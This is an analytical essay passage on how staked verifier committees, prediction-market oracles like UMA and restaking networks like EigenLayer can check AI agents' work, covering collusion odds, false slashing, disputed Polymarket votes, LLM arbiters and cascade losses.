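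Random selection works against a small cartel because the draw will usually include too few of its members, but it doesn't work against a cartel that holds most of the stake. Budish and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol can guarantee targeted punishment of an attacker with two thirds of the stake if it must also keep running whenever misbehaving verifiers hold less than a third. Appealing to other verifiers wouldn't help either, since most of them would belong to the cartel.

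**One owner behind many accounts** can corrupt a panel more easily than a cartel can, because there are no partners who might defect or report the scheme. Drawing verifiers in proportion to stake removes the advantage of opening extra accounts, since $10 million of stake gets the same expected number of seats whether it is in one account or fifty. However, a rich owner can still gain seats by buying more stake. In the Kleros trial, the largest single address held 32 percent of the stake in the median session. An owner with that share would win a majority of a three-seat panel in 24 percent of draws, and of a seven-seat panel in 15 percent. The real concentration may have been higher, because one person can control several addresses.

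Identity checks can show whether accounts belong to different people or companies. Kleros supports a registry meant to list each human once, but Kleros jurors settle challenges to its entries, so a corrupted court could also corrupt the registry. Even when accounts belong to different people, their decisions may not be independent. Jurors can pool their work, which *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* notes may go unnoticed, and verifiers can share one machine's output.

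**An operator that secretly owns verifiers** can approve its own forged results and keep all the profit. It also loses less if it gets caught, because EigenAI's verifiers receive part of the slashed stake.

Alves and colleagues list cartels of operators among EigenAI's remaining risks and propose spreading stake more widely and choosing committees at random. Their threat model covers only collusion among verifiers who hold a minority of the stake. *ERC-8004*'s registry offers less protection, because the agent's owner could name a verifier it controls. A client who insists on an independent verifier still has to find out whether the verifier and the agent share an owner.

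### The odds of drawing a corrupt committee

Random selection is the main protection in three of these cases. How much it protects depends on the size of the committee and the share of the pool that is corrupt. If k votes decide the outcome, a committee of n falls into corrupt hands with probability

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where X is the number of corrupt members, p is the corrupt share of the pool, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. The formula assumes a pool much larger than the committee. The table applies it to two results: approving a forged transfer with 60 percent of the votes, as in the running example, and slashing an honest operator under EigenAI's rule, which takes just over a third.

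| Committee size | Corrupt share of the pool | Can approve a forgery | Can slash an honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 62% |
| 30 | 20% | 0.0002% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 40% | 2.1% | 71% |

Tripling the committee sharply reduces the chance that the committee will approve a forgery in both cases, but it requires 30 runs of the model per dispute instead of 10. When 40 percent of the pool is corrupt, the larger committee also makes false slashing more likely, because a larger sample resembles the pool more closely and 40 percent is more than the third needed to slash an honest operator.

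These odds also depend on counting corrupt verifiers correctly. A service that believes 20 percent of its pool is corrupt may have overlooked a firm that controls another 20 percent through separate accounts. With a committee of ten, the chance of approving a forgery would then be about 26 times what the service calculated.

### False accusation

Under EigenAI's published procedure, four dishonest members of a committee of ten can convict an honest operator. On a committee of thirty, it takes eleven.

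The committee's majority output then replaces the disputed one. But if six honest members got the same result as the operator, the replacement matches the operator's original output, and the operator would lose its stake for an answer that the same procedure accepts as correct.

Alves and colleagues argue that honest operators are safe because an honest re-run always produces the same bytes, but this protects operators only from honest verifiers. If exactly two thirds of the verifiers' stake is honest, the minimum the design assumes, about 44 percent of randomly drawn ten-member committees would have four or more dishonest members.

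The enclaves make false votes harder, but verifiers may be able to sway the verdict just by not voting. The published formula divides the confirming votes by the size of the whole committee, so if four verifiers switched off their machines, their missing votes would count against the operator. Alves and colleagues write elsewhere that the remaining honest majority can still reach a verdict when some members are offline, which suggests they did not intend this.

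An attacker who can get honest operators slashed can also threaten them. Suppose 20 percent of the pool is corrupt, the committee has ten members, and a challenger loses a $5,000 bond if the challenge fails. Each false challenge has a 12 percent chance of taking the operator's $100,000 stake, so the operator's expected loss is about $12,000. An operator concerned only with money would pay up to that amount to avoid a single challenge, and perhaps more to avoid a series.

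The operator has reason to believe the threat if the attacker would profit from carrying it out. If the challenger receives half of the slashed stake, a false challenge earns about $1,600 on average after lost bonds. If the service burns the stake instead, the same challenge loses about $4,400 on average, which makes the threat less credible. Raising the bond above roughly $6,900 would also make false challenges unprofitable, but honest challengers would have to post the larger bond too.

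Some attackers would accept a financial loss to drive other participants out. *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018) analyses this strategy among blockchain validators, where attackers reduce others' earnings so that they leave. Those who remain may then earn more or find it easier to gain a majority. An AI operator could have the same motive to get a rival slashed, especially if there are only a few operators and clients can't tell a false conviction from a true one.

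A service could require seven of ten verifiers to agree on the same output, different from the operator's, before it slashes anyone. Convicting an honest operator would then take seven dishonest verifiers instead of four, but four could protect a guilty operator by refusing to agree. In general, if a conviction requires k of ten votes, k dishonest verifiers can convict an honest operator and 11 − k can block the conviction of a guilty one.

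The vote to stop the company's transfer can have a lower threshold than the vote to slash the operator's stake. Four objections could stop the transfer, while slashing would require seven matching results. Four dishonest verifiers could still delay honest transfers, which would be a serious nuisance for a company that needed to pay on time, but they could no longer threaten an honest operator with the loss of its stake.

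## Staked votes on questions that need judgement

When verifiers rule on a matter of judgement, such as whether an investment was sensible, penalizing the losing side encourages them to predict one another's opinions. Staked votes on AI agents' decisions have almost no track record, but staked outsiders have ruled on thousands of contested facts for prediction markets. These markets sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a smart contract holds the traders' money. The contract can't access outside information, so it relies on an oracle, a system that reports facts to a blockchain. For most questions, Polymarket uses UMA, whose token holders vote on answers that traders dispute.

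### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose a market takes bets on whether two countries will sign a treaty by the end of March. On April 1, somebody proposes "No" and posts a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute that answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays the holders of "No" shares, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

According to Polymarket, a first dispute only starts a new round of proposals, and a second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. Traders and voters argue about the evidence for a day or two on Discord, a chat service. The token holders then have a day to submit hidden votes and another to reveal them. A disputed market takes four to six days to settle.

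Each vote counts in proportion to the UMA tokens the voter has staked. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if the voters together have staked at least 5 million tokens and those who back it hold at least 65 percent of all staked tokens. Otherwise the question goes to another vote, and UMA can delete it after four failed rounds.

Voters who back a losing answer or don't vote lose 0.1 percent of their stake, and the winning voters share the money. For someone with a $200,000 stake, like each verifier in the running example, one losing vote costs $200. They also earn roughly 17 percent a year for staking, or $34,000, so an occasional losing vote barely reduces their income.

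Missing many votes matters more. Briefs' *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (2026) counts 230 contested contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading volume. If all of them had gone to a vote, a staker who ignored them all would have lost about a fifth of their stake that month. Stakers therefore have a strong reason to vote on everything, including questions they haven't had time to research.

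According to UMA's *FAQs*, the penalties give voters an incentive to side with the majority, and the truth is the answer they will most easily converge on. But nobody outside the vote decides whether the majority was right. A coalition that wins the vote for a false answer loses no stake and collects tokens from the honest minority, as in Kleros.

UMA relies mainly on its token's price to deter corrupt votes. Stakers must wait a week to withdraw, and UMA expects a corrupt verdict to wreck the price before they can sell. That would hurt a cartel that holds most of the tokens, but it does little to stop a small holder from accepting an ordinary bribe or a P + ε offer. UMA also overstates the cost of an attack by assuming that the attacker must buy 65 percent of all UMA tokens. The voting rule requires only 65 percent of the staked tokens, and large holders already own many of those.

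### Few disputes and few deciding votes

Traders dispute few proposals. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) puts the share at about 1.5 percent. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes among 159,447 Polymarket proposals, or about 1 percent. Even fewer reach a vote, because the second proposal often stands. Polymarket's own figure, reported by Webull, is 0.2 percent of contracts.

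Many of the votes concern simple mistakes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,323 UMA votes by result. In 54 percent, the voters decided the proposer had answered too early. They chose "Yes" in 25 percent, "No" in 19 percent and "Unknown" in 2 percent.

These figures are encouraging, but a verification service for AI agents may not match them. Every Polymarket question has traders on both sides who lose money if a false answer stands, and most of the evidence is in the news. In the running example, the company may be the only party that loses from a bad transfer, and the evidence may be in its private files. A low dispute rate could then mean that nobody was checking.

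Disputes also become more common as the sums grow, according to Coinlive's summary of a Bloomberg analysis. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) counts more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

A few wallets decide most of these votes. The *SoK* on prediction markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6 percent of votes as of October 2025, and the largest thirteen controlled more than 65 percent. Those thirteen could therefore impose any answer they agreed on. The top five could not, but together they could block any answer, since blocking takes only a little over 35 percent. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may be in control.

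Bloomberg analysed three years of votes from more than 6,400 addresses. As Coinlive reports it, nine addresses held nearly half of the voting power and were on the winning side in almost every dispute. Their owners may be well informed, or smaller voters may follow them. With that much power, they would also win most votes just by agreeing with one another.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues use it as their main example of a failed settlement. The two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement when somebody proposed "Yes" as the answer. Others disputed the proposal, and UMA's voters then settled the question as "Yes".

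On one account, a large holder of UMA tokens used their voting power to turn a losing bet into a winning one. A report in The Block at the time described a "governance attack" by a UMA whale (crypto slang for a large holder), and Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented".

The other explanation, which doesn't require a plot, is that regular voters expected "Yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty. *SoK* cites the mineral deal as an example of how this can happen: if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on, others may be afraid to vote for the right one.

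The two accounts are compatible. If voting power was spread roughly as it was that October, even the five largest wallets together could not have reached 65 percent, so a manipulator would have needed other voters to vote the same way. The penalty rule gave those voters a reason to do so. Someone with a $200,000 stake who expected "Yes" to win would have lost $200 by honestly voting against it, and the vote would probably not have changed the result.

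Hidden ballots are supposed to prevent this kind of following, but voters can announce their choice in UMA's public chat before anyone reveals a vote, and smaller voters can read it there. Barron's (2026) describes a later market whose price seemed to move because a voter with about 10 percent of the vote had announced a "Yes" on Discord.

It is less clear who profited, but Liu and colleagues explain how a manipulator could. Once the true answer is obvious, shares in the false one trade near zero. If shares in a false "Yes" cost 5 cents, an attacker can buy a million of them for $50,000 and collect $1 million when the voters rule "Yes". The attacker doesn't need to bribe anyone, because voters who hold the same shares will profit too.

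The evidence that anyone did this is indirect. DL News found that prominent members of one trading channel had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and had rarely lost money on them. One of them, who denied wrongdoing, was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets. Manipulation would produce that pattern, but so would skill at reading the markets' rules closely. The pattern also doesn't show that anyone who voted on the mineral deal had bet on it.

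### Voters with money on the answer

Later investigations found that many UMA voters do bet on Polymarket. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The Journal also found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract.

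Barron's found a much higher rate of conflicts. It randomly sampled 50 predictions that UMA voters had settled over four months, and in 36 of them (72 percent), at least one voter had a live bet on the answer. A sample of 50 could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, too little to explain the difference from the Journal's one in five. The Journal looked at a longer period, and the two newspapers may have linked wallets to accounts differently.

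The voters' choices matched their bets in all 36 cases, but this doesn't prove that the bets changed the votes. Somebody who has studied a question and believes the answer is "Yes" might honestly buy "Yes" shares and vote the same way. A voter known as Scout, quoted by Webull, routinely bets on the disputes they help to settle and defends the practice. Still, the penalty is too small to deter such a voter from voting to protect a bet. With a $200,000 stake and a $50,000 bet, Scout would lose $200 for a wrong vote but could lose the whole $50,000 if the verdict went against the bet.

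A company's private transfer has no public market of this kind, so a verifier would have to arrange a side deal with the operator or own the operator outright. Either would take more effort than buying shares on a website, but would be harder to discover, since the newspapers found these conflicts only because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain.

### When the rules don't settle the answer

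The largest disputes have often been about what words mean. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers, and people disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. Trading on the question had exceeded $200 million, and the voters settled on "No".

In June 2026, traders argued over whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, had sold any by the end of May. It had, but it announced the sale only after the deadline. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, one trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 argued that the voters had no choice, because Polymarket had changed the rules and UMA had to apply them as written. Another said the sale date should count, not the disclosure date.

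Clarifications like this are common. Nechepurenko found 1,549 from the markets' creators. Most arrived after the contract had requested an answer from UMA but before anyone had proposed one. They make the voters' job easier, but they also give the platform much of the power the vote was supposed to take from it.

Disputes about AI agents would raise the same problem. Suppose the company in the running example tells its agent to use "low-risk" funds, and the agent picks one that lends to property developers. Ten verifiers can study the fund and still disagree about what "low-risk" meant. The company could clarify the instruction afterwards, but an operator who stands to lose $100,000 would reasonably object.

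### Matching the stake to the prize

In UMA, the stake behind a vote has no fixed relation to the money that depends on it. Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that sets the required stake separately for each disputed market. Voters must commit enough that the cost of corruption, αS, at least equals π, so the total stake required is

r = π/α

The protocol estimates π from the market's open interest, the total value of the positions that still depend on the answer. The rule requires $1.67 million for the company's $1 million transfer, where six of ten votes decide. The ten verifiers have $2 million between them, so the vote can go ahead.

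Voters can commit the same stake to several markets at once, as long as their shares of those markets' requirements don't add up to more than the stake they have. A voter's share of each market's requirement is proportional to the voter's share of the stake committed there. In the running example, each verifier's share for one transfer is a tenth of $1.67 million, or $167,000. A second transfer of the same size would bring the total to $333,000, more than the verifier's $200,000 stake, so the second vote has to wait.

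This solves the problem of ten clients each comparing the same $1.2 million cost of corruption with only their own $1 million. Reusing stake also creates no extra security. Liu and colleagues prove that if voters will commit stake wherever the protocol needs it, the protocol can support the same sets of markets with or without reuse. In both cases, the markets' stake requirements must add up to no more than the total stake. Reuse helps only by making that limit easier to reach when voters choose which markets to back.

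Their security theorem is that no coalition can profit by corrupting any set of markets that passes both tests. To carry a false answer in a market, the coalition must use at least a share α of the stake there. If the prize is divided among its members in proportion to the stake each one used, no member's part is larger than the stake that member used in that market, because the market's total stake is at least π/α. Because of the limit on reuse, a member's parts from all the corrupted markets add up to no more than the member's whole stake. The coalition therefore gains at most what slashing takes from it.

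### The trusted second tier

The theorem holds only if somebody slashes the winners of a corrupt vote. The protocol leaves this to a second tier, a trusted authority that reviews a verdict when someone posts a bond and appeals. Liu and colleagues assume that somebody appeals every manipulated verdict in time and that the authority always slashes the right people. If the authority punished only 80 percent of manipulations, the company's transfer would need $2.08 million of stake, more than the ten verifiers have. If an attacker could corrupt the authority too, no amount of stake would be enough.

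This is a large assumption, since it supplies what UMA lacks. A company that trusts an arbitrator to decide who lied could ask the same arbitrator to rule on every dispute. The staked vote saves the arbitrator's time, which helps when disputes are frequent, but the company must still trust the arbitrator.

The second tier also can't reverse a payout. The protocol pays traders as soon as the vote ends and keeps only the voters' stake locked for longer, 48 hours in the simulations. Victims are compensated from the slashed stake instead. In the running example, six dishonest verifiers would lose $1.2 million, enough to repay the company's $1 million. EigenAI's published rules include no such compensation.

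Two further assumptions of the model matter for AI agents. The first is that every question has one correct answer, which excludes the Strategy market and the "low-risk" fund. The second is that everyone who votes has done the checking, so the model doesn't cover voters who copy an announcement on Discord or commit to the usual answer without looking.

### What the voters would cost

Stake protects a vote only if the people who hold it take part, and checking takes time. The protocol therefore offers a fixed reward for each market, which voters share in proportion to the stake they commit. A voter joins if their share is worth the effort of checking. Since that effort is the same for large and small stakes, a smaller total reward is enough to attract large holders.

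Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions from before June 2026, using the real open interest and stakes of UMA's voters at the time. They had no data on the cost of checking, so they tried three average costs: $0.20 for a check with an AI model's help, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time and $4 for about twenty minutes. For each market and each average, they ran 1,000 simulations with costs that varied among voters.

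For 24 of the 3,029 markets, the protocol required more than the total stake in UMA, so about 99.2 percent could be admitted. The table gives the reward that was enough for 99 percent of the admitted markets.

| Average cost of a check | Reward per market |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | about $20 |
| $1 | about $120 |
| $4 | about $480 |

These sums are small enough that one forfeited $750 bond would cover any of them. But the 24 excluded markets had the largest prizes relative to the available stake, so they may account for much more than 0.8 percent of the money. The simulation also treats each market as if it were the only one open, so it doesn't test the limit on reused stake. In a busy month, some of the 3,005 admissible markets would have to wait.

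The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. The protocol would therefore leave many verdicts to very few people, much as UMA does now. The theorem still holds, since even a single voter with enough to lose has no reason to lie. But if that voter makes an honest mistake, nobody can outvote them.

Judging an AI agent's work would usually cost more than $4. In this model the reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking. If a specialist needed an hour at $200 to assess an investment, the reward for 99 percent of markets would be about $24,000. The company might pay that to settle a $1 million dispute, but not a $10,000 one.

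### Language models as arbiters

Language models could make such checks much cheaper. Kota reports that UMA's experimental bot settles questions for about half a cent each, with roughly 90 percent accuracy. *SoK* summarises a 2025 study by the oracle company Chainlink in which a model answered 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly. The model got 99.7 percent of sports questions right, but 84.3 percent of political ones.

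Most of those questions were probably easy, because traders dispute so few. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, looked only at disputed markets. They gave five models with web search the rules of 259 settled markets and told them to use only information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 did best and agreed with the official result in 89.58 percent of cases. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were close behind, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, agreed in 71.43 percent.

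The test measured agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model that gave the right answer on the mineral deal would have counted as wrong. The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Wen and colleagues included markets with a single dispute, which Polymarket settles without a vote if nobody disputes the second proposal. And the models were told not to look at later news, but it isn't clear that anything stopped them.

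Kota used a better standard of truth: 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange whose own staff settle its markets. All had closed after April 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. Three models received the same ten or fewer search results for each question. They came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. (The text names OpenAI's model as GPT-5 nano, the tables as GPT-4o.)

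| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority of three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's arguments | 76.11% |

Always answering "No" would have scored 59 percent. Adding two more models to the best one barely helped, because all three tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time. If three models with 82 percent accuracy made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time.

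Discussion made the results worse. Among the questions both methods answered, only the confidence-weighted vote was right on 117, and only the debating models were right on 37. Kota blames models that argued confidently for a wrong answer and persuaded the others. UMA's voters also discuss the evidence before they vote, though nobody has measured whether that helps.

The most useful finding is that when all three models agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.87 percent of the time. A service could let models settle those disputes and send the rest to people. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably do better on questions that depend on finding and reading evidence, but they still can't find an answer that the rules don't contain.

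Even good accuracy may not be enough to justify slashing. Suppose Kota's best panel acted as the second tier and took the whole $200,000 stake of any verifier it judged wrong. If it erred as often as it did on the Kalshi questions, an honest and correct verifier would lose about $33,000 on average per appealed verdict. With only the unanimous and confident rulings, the average loss would be about $4,300, still far more than any likely fee.

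A service could instead define the correct verdict as the output of a named model on a fixed file of evidence. Any verifier could then check the ruling by re-running the model, as it would to detect a swapped output, but the re-run would repeat any bias. An operator that knew which model would judge could also try different versions of its evidence on that model until one won.

### Copying the token without the culprits

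EigenLayer proposes to make everyone who uses its token, EIGEN, the final authority on "intersubjective" faults, which observers can plainly see but code can't prove. Users would exercise this authority by forking the token. An example of such a fault is voters declaring a treaty signed when no one has signed it.

Suppose the company's ten verifiers have staked EIGEN, and six of them approve an obviously false verdict. A challenger posts a bond and creates a copy of the token in which those six have lost their stake. Exchanges, services and holders then choose which version to use. If they move to the copy, the original becomes nearly worthless, and the six lose their money even though they won the vote. The design separates the token that people stake from one that they can hold or trade without following each dispute.

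A fork would supply the punishment that UMA lacks without appointing an arbitrator. It might have suited the mineral deal, since anyone could check that the two countries had not reached an agreement. It would have worked badly for Zelensky's jacket, because reasonable observers disagreed and the fork could have left two rival tokens, either of which could be considered the honest one. Most disputes about whether an agent made a sensible investment look more like the jacket dispute.

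A fork also requires attention from people who have no interest in the original dispute, and they are unlikely to give it to 230 contested contracts a month. An attacker who keeps each theft small may never provoke a fork. The fork can cancel only EIGEN, because EigenLayer cannot change Ethereum's record of who owns ether, so verifiers who have staked only restaked ether would lose nothing.

Nobody is known to have forked EIGEN over a false verdict. The threat of a fork therefore deters attackers only if they believe that thousands of strangers would make the effort to carry it out.

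## Reused stake and losses that strike many verifiers at once

Even if liars always lose their stake, they can lose it only once. Restaking is cheap because it lets verifiers pledge the same money to several services. Suppose the ten verifiers in the running example also pledge their $2 million to a second service, where another company has $1 million at risk and six votes again decide. Six corrupt verifiers still have only $1.2 million to lose, but they can now gain $2 million by robbing both companies. A single service with ten clients has the same problem, but it can cap the total value it approves. When the clients belong to separate services, nobody may be tracking the total.

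### A graph of verifiers and services

Durvasula and Roughgarden study how much reuse is safe in *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024). Their model is a graph that links each verifier to every service its stake backs. Each verifier has a stake, and each service has a profit from corruption, π, and a corruption threshold, α.

Chitra and Pai (2024), in *How much should you pay for restaking security?*, extend this model and set out its two conditions for an attack. A group of verifiers can profitably attack a set of services if

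- the group holds at least a share α of the stake behind every service in the set, and
- the profits from all those services add up to at least the group's total stake.

Suppose three verifiers have staked 1 unit each, and the same 3 units back four services. Corrupting a service takes all three verifiers and gains the attacker 1 unit. Attacking one service loses 3 units to gain 1, and attacking three breaks even. But attacking all four at once gains 4 units for the same loss of 3. The network is therefore unsafe even though each service, considered alone, seems to have three times the stake it needs.

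The model pessimistically assumes that verifiers will join any attack that at least breaks even, and that they can find one another to organise it.

### How far a loss can spread

A network that is safe today can become unsafe after an accident, because lost stake no longer deters anyone. Say a software bug destroys a fraction ψ of all stake. Some services may now be worth attacking, the attackers lose their stakes too, and this may expose further services. Durvasula and Roughgarden show that a safety margin limits the damage. If the stake that any group would lose exceeds its possible profit by a factor of at least 1 + γ before the accident, the total loss is at most

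(1 + 1/γ)ψ

Let D be the stake lost in the accident, B the stake lost in all the later attacks, and P the attackers' total profit. The attacks were profitable, so P is at least B. Before the accident, the verifiers who lost D and those who lost B could have carried out the same attacks together, so the margin guarantees that D + B was at least (1 + γ)P. Therefore D + B ≥ (1 + γ)B, so B is at most D/γ, and the total loss D + B is at most (1 + 1/γ)D.

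With a 10 percent margin, a loss of 0.1 percent of all stake can grow to 1.1 percent at most. Thinner margins give much less protection:

| Margin (γ) | Largest total loss after a 0.1% shock |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% | Everything |

The margin has to hold for every possible combination of services, so one service's stake isn't enough to calculate it. Suppose ten services form a chain. Each has three verifiers with $200,000 apiece, and an attacker needs all three to corrupt the service. Neighbouring services share one verifier, so the chain has 21 verifiers with $4.2 million in total. An attacker gains $410,000 from each corrupted service. Each service looks safe on its own, with $600,000 at stake against a gain of $410,000, but an attack on all ten would gain $4.1 million for a loss of $4.2 million, which leaves the network a margin of only 2.4 percent.

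Suppose a bug destroys the $200,000 stake of the verifier at one end of the chain. The two verifiers left at that service can then gain $410,000 by corrupting it and lose only their $400,000 in stake. Once their stake is gone, the next service also has only two verifiers left, and the attacks continue to the far end of the chain. The bug destroys $200,000, and the attacks that follow destroy the rest of the $4.2 million. The last service is corrupted even though it shared no verifier with the first and began with 46 percent more stake than the profit from corrupting it.

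If each service were worth $380,000 instead, the cascade would never start, because the first two verifiers would lose $400,000 to gain $380,000. The margin would be 10.5 percent, but the bound would still allow a loss of half the stake because it describes the worst network with that margin. Many networks will lose less.

A cascade must end, because each attack uses up at least one more verifier. After the 0.1 percent shock with a 10 percent margin, the attackers can lose at most 1 percent of all stake, so if every verifier holds at least 0.01 percent, there can be at most 100 attacks. Chitra and Pai redraw an example from Durvasula and Roughgarden in which twelve equal verifiers back six services. Losing one verifier sets off four attacks that use up the other eleven.

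Even a good bound on total losses doesn't protect any particular service. Restaking systems held more than $20 billion in 2024, and 1.1 percent of that is $220 million, about 110 times the stake in the running example. A small verification service for AI agents could lose all its stake in a cascade that destroyed only a small fraction of the network's total. To be safe on its own, the service would have to count only the stake that would remain if every other service failed.

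### Is a uniform margin the right safeguard?

Chitra and Pai object that a network-wide margin is an inefficient way to stop cascades. They imagine two services that share a verifier, one that an attacker could exploit for $1,000 and another worth $1 billion. In their account, the small service would need to attract stake in proportion to the combined $1,000,001,000.

The figures don't fit the rest of their example, whose assumptions require each profit to be less than twice the other. They also overstate the burden on the small service. A 10 percent margin would require about $100 million of spare stake across the two services, but the small one's proportional share is $100. The objection still points to a real difficulty, because if the large service doesn't buy its share, the small one is exposed and can't make up the shortfall.

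Chitra and Pai's alternative relies on rewards. Services pay less to verifiers who increase the overlap between services, which limits how much an attacker can gain from a single group. Services also pay enough to attract new verifiers when an attack removes some, leaving the remaining attackers with too small a share for a second attack. Chitra and Pai consider this realistic because issuers of liquid restaking tokens (tradable claims on restaked assets) managed more than half of restaked capital and already adjusted where they placed it.

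They also assume that attacks have diminishing returns. In one version of their model, attacking n services worth $1 million each yields only √n million dollars, so 100 services yield $10 million instead of $100 million. The loss beyond the initial shock then halves each time the number of services quadruples.

This result is a poor fit for AI agents. Diminishing returns make sense for an attacker who must buy stake in every service, since the purchases drive up the price. But an attacker who already controls six verifiers can approve a second false transfer as easily as the first. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) also criticises the assumption that honest verifiers can move their stake immediately after an attack, because congestion or censorship on the blockchain could delay them. Even a short delay could leave time for a second false transfer, which might take only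 seconds.

The rewards might also be expensive. With 100 services, a profit of $1 million from each and equal stakes of $200,000, one condition in the proof requires each service to pay its verifiers, in total, at least 101 times what it costs one of them to take part. Split among ten verifiers, that is about ten times each one's costs. Chitra and Pai leave tests on live networks to future work.

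### Stake that stretches

In the models above, a verifier pledges either its whole stake to a service or none of it. Bar-Zur and Eyal let verifiers pledge part of their stake to each service, and the pledges can add up to more than the whole. Suppose a verifier with $200,000 pledges $100,000 to each of three services. If one service slashes its $100,000, the other two are still backed by the full amount they were promised, but both now depend on the same remaining $100,000.

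Bar-Zur and Eyal also consider an outsider who is willing to lose money. In one example, a service has 40 units of stake, an attack needs half of it, and the profit is 5. Verifiers would lose 20 units to gain 5, so an outsider could cover their loss by paying them 15. Without the outsider, an accident would have to destroy 30 of the 40 units before verifiers could attack without losing money. A network can therefore withstand large accidents and still be fairly cheap for a malicious competitor to break.

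In Bar-Zur and Eyal's sample networks of ten to twelve verifiers, reusing stake does not change how much is needed to make attacks unprofitable when the attack threshold is a whole number of verifiers, such as five out of ten. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues proved about prediction markets. When the threshold falls between whole numbers, reuse lowers the requirement. With eleven verifiers and a threshold of one half, an attack on every service needs the full pledges of five verifiers and half the pledges of a sixth. If each verifier has pledged twice its stake in total, using half the sixth's pledges is enough to make it lose its whole stake. Reuse also lets spare stake help wherever something goes wrong. Bar-Zur and Eyal report that elastic networks often withstand bribes and faulty services better than existing designs, and that combining Ethereum and the restaked services in one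 network is sometimes more robust than dividing the same stake between them. Their samples assume identical verifiers, so it is unclear how large the advantage would be in a real network.

Checking a real network for profitable attacks is also hard. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that finding one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. A simpler test, much like the one Liu and colleagues use, requires that each service have more than π/α of stake and that each verifier's shares of those requirements add up to less than its own stake. Passing this test guarantees that a network is safe, but a network that fails may also be safe.

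### EigenLayer's dedicated stake

EigenLayer originally let any service slash the whole stake of any verifier (EigenLayer calls them "operators") who had signed up to that service. Consensys' *What is EigenLayer?* argues that sharing stake between services gives each one far more security than it could afford alone.

The drawback was that a service with a bug in its slashing code could destroy stake that other services relied on. According to Eigen Labs' *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model*, the original design needed a common committee to veto bad slashings, and each new service needed approval to join. Services could not be sure that the stake would still be there when they needed it.

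On April 17, 2025, EigenLayer switched to "unique stake". A verifier now divides its stake among groups of verifiers that the services set up, and only the service that created a group can slash the stake dedicated to that group. Under the accounting rule in EigenCloud's *Strategies and Magnitudes*, a verifier can't dedicate more than 100 percent of its stake in total. A verifier can stop taking work immediately, but its dedicated stake stays slashable for another 14 days, according to EigenLayer's *ELIP-002* discussion. If someone discovers a false verdict after that, it may be too late to slash that stake.

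This prevents the chain of losses in the earlier example, because a slashing at one service no longer takes stake from the next. A service can also rely on the total stake dedicated to it, because nobody else can take that stake.

Dedicating stake to individual services leaves each service with much less of it. If the ten verifiers in the running example divide their $2 million equally among five services, each service has $400,000, and corrupting six verifiers costs $240,000. Protecting a $1 million transfer takes more than $1.67 million of dedicated stake, which leaves less than $333,000 for all the other services. Each service must also pay for its stake alone. If stakers want an extra 1 percent a year on $2 million, five services sharing that stake would each pay $4,000 a year, but a service that wants all of it to itself must pay $20,000.

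Dedicated stake also makes it cheaper to outvote honest verifiers. Eigen Labs gives an example in which three verifiers have 300 ether between them and dedicate 30 to a service. If votes are weighted by total ether, a dishonest newcomer needs about 301 ether to win, but the service can't slash any of it. If votes are weighted by dedicated ether, the service can slash the newcomer's stake, but the newcomer needs only 30.1 ether to win.

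Eigen Labs suggests requiring a majority by both measures. Bar-Zur and Eyal think this adds little, because an attacker can borrow the part that isn't at risk. Borrowing the other 271 ether for two weeks at 5 percent a year would cost about half an ether.

Symbiotic, a rival of EigenLayer, offers a setting that lets verifiers reuse stake across several networks. Even EigenLayer hasn't eliminated reuse, because ether dedicated to a service can still be securing Ethereum. EigenLayer's contract documentation separately covers cases in which Ethereum and a service both slash the same ether.

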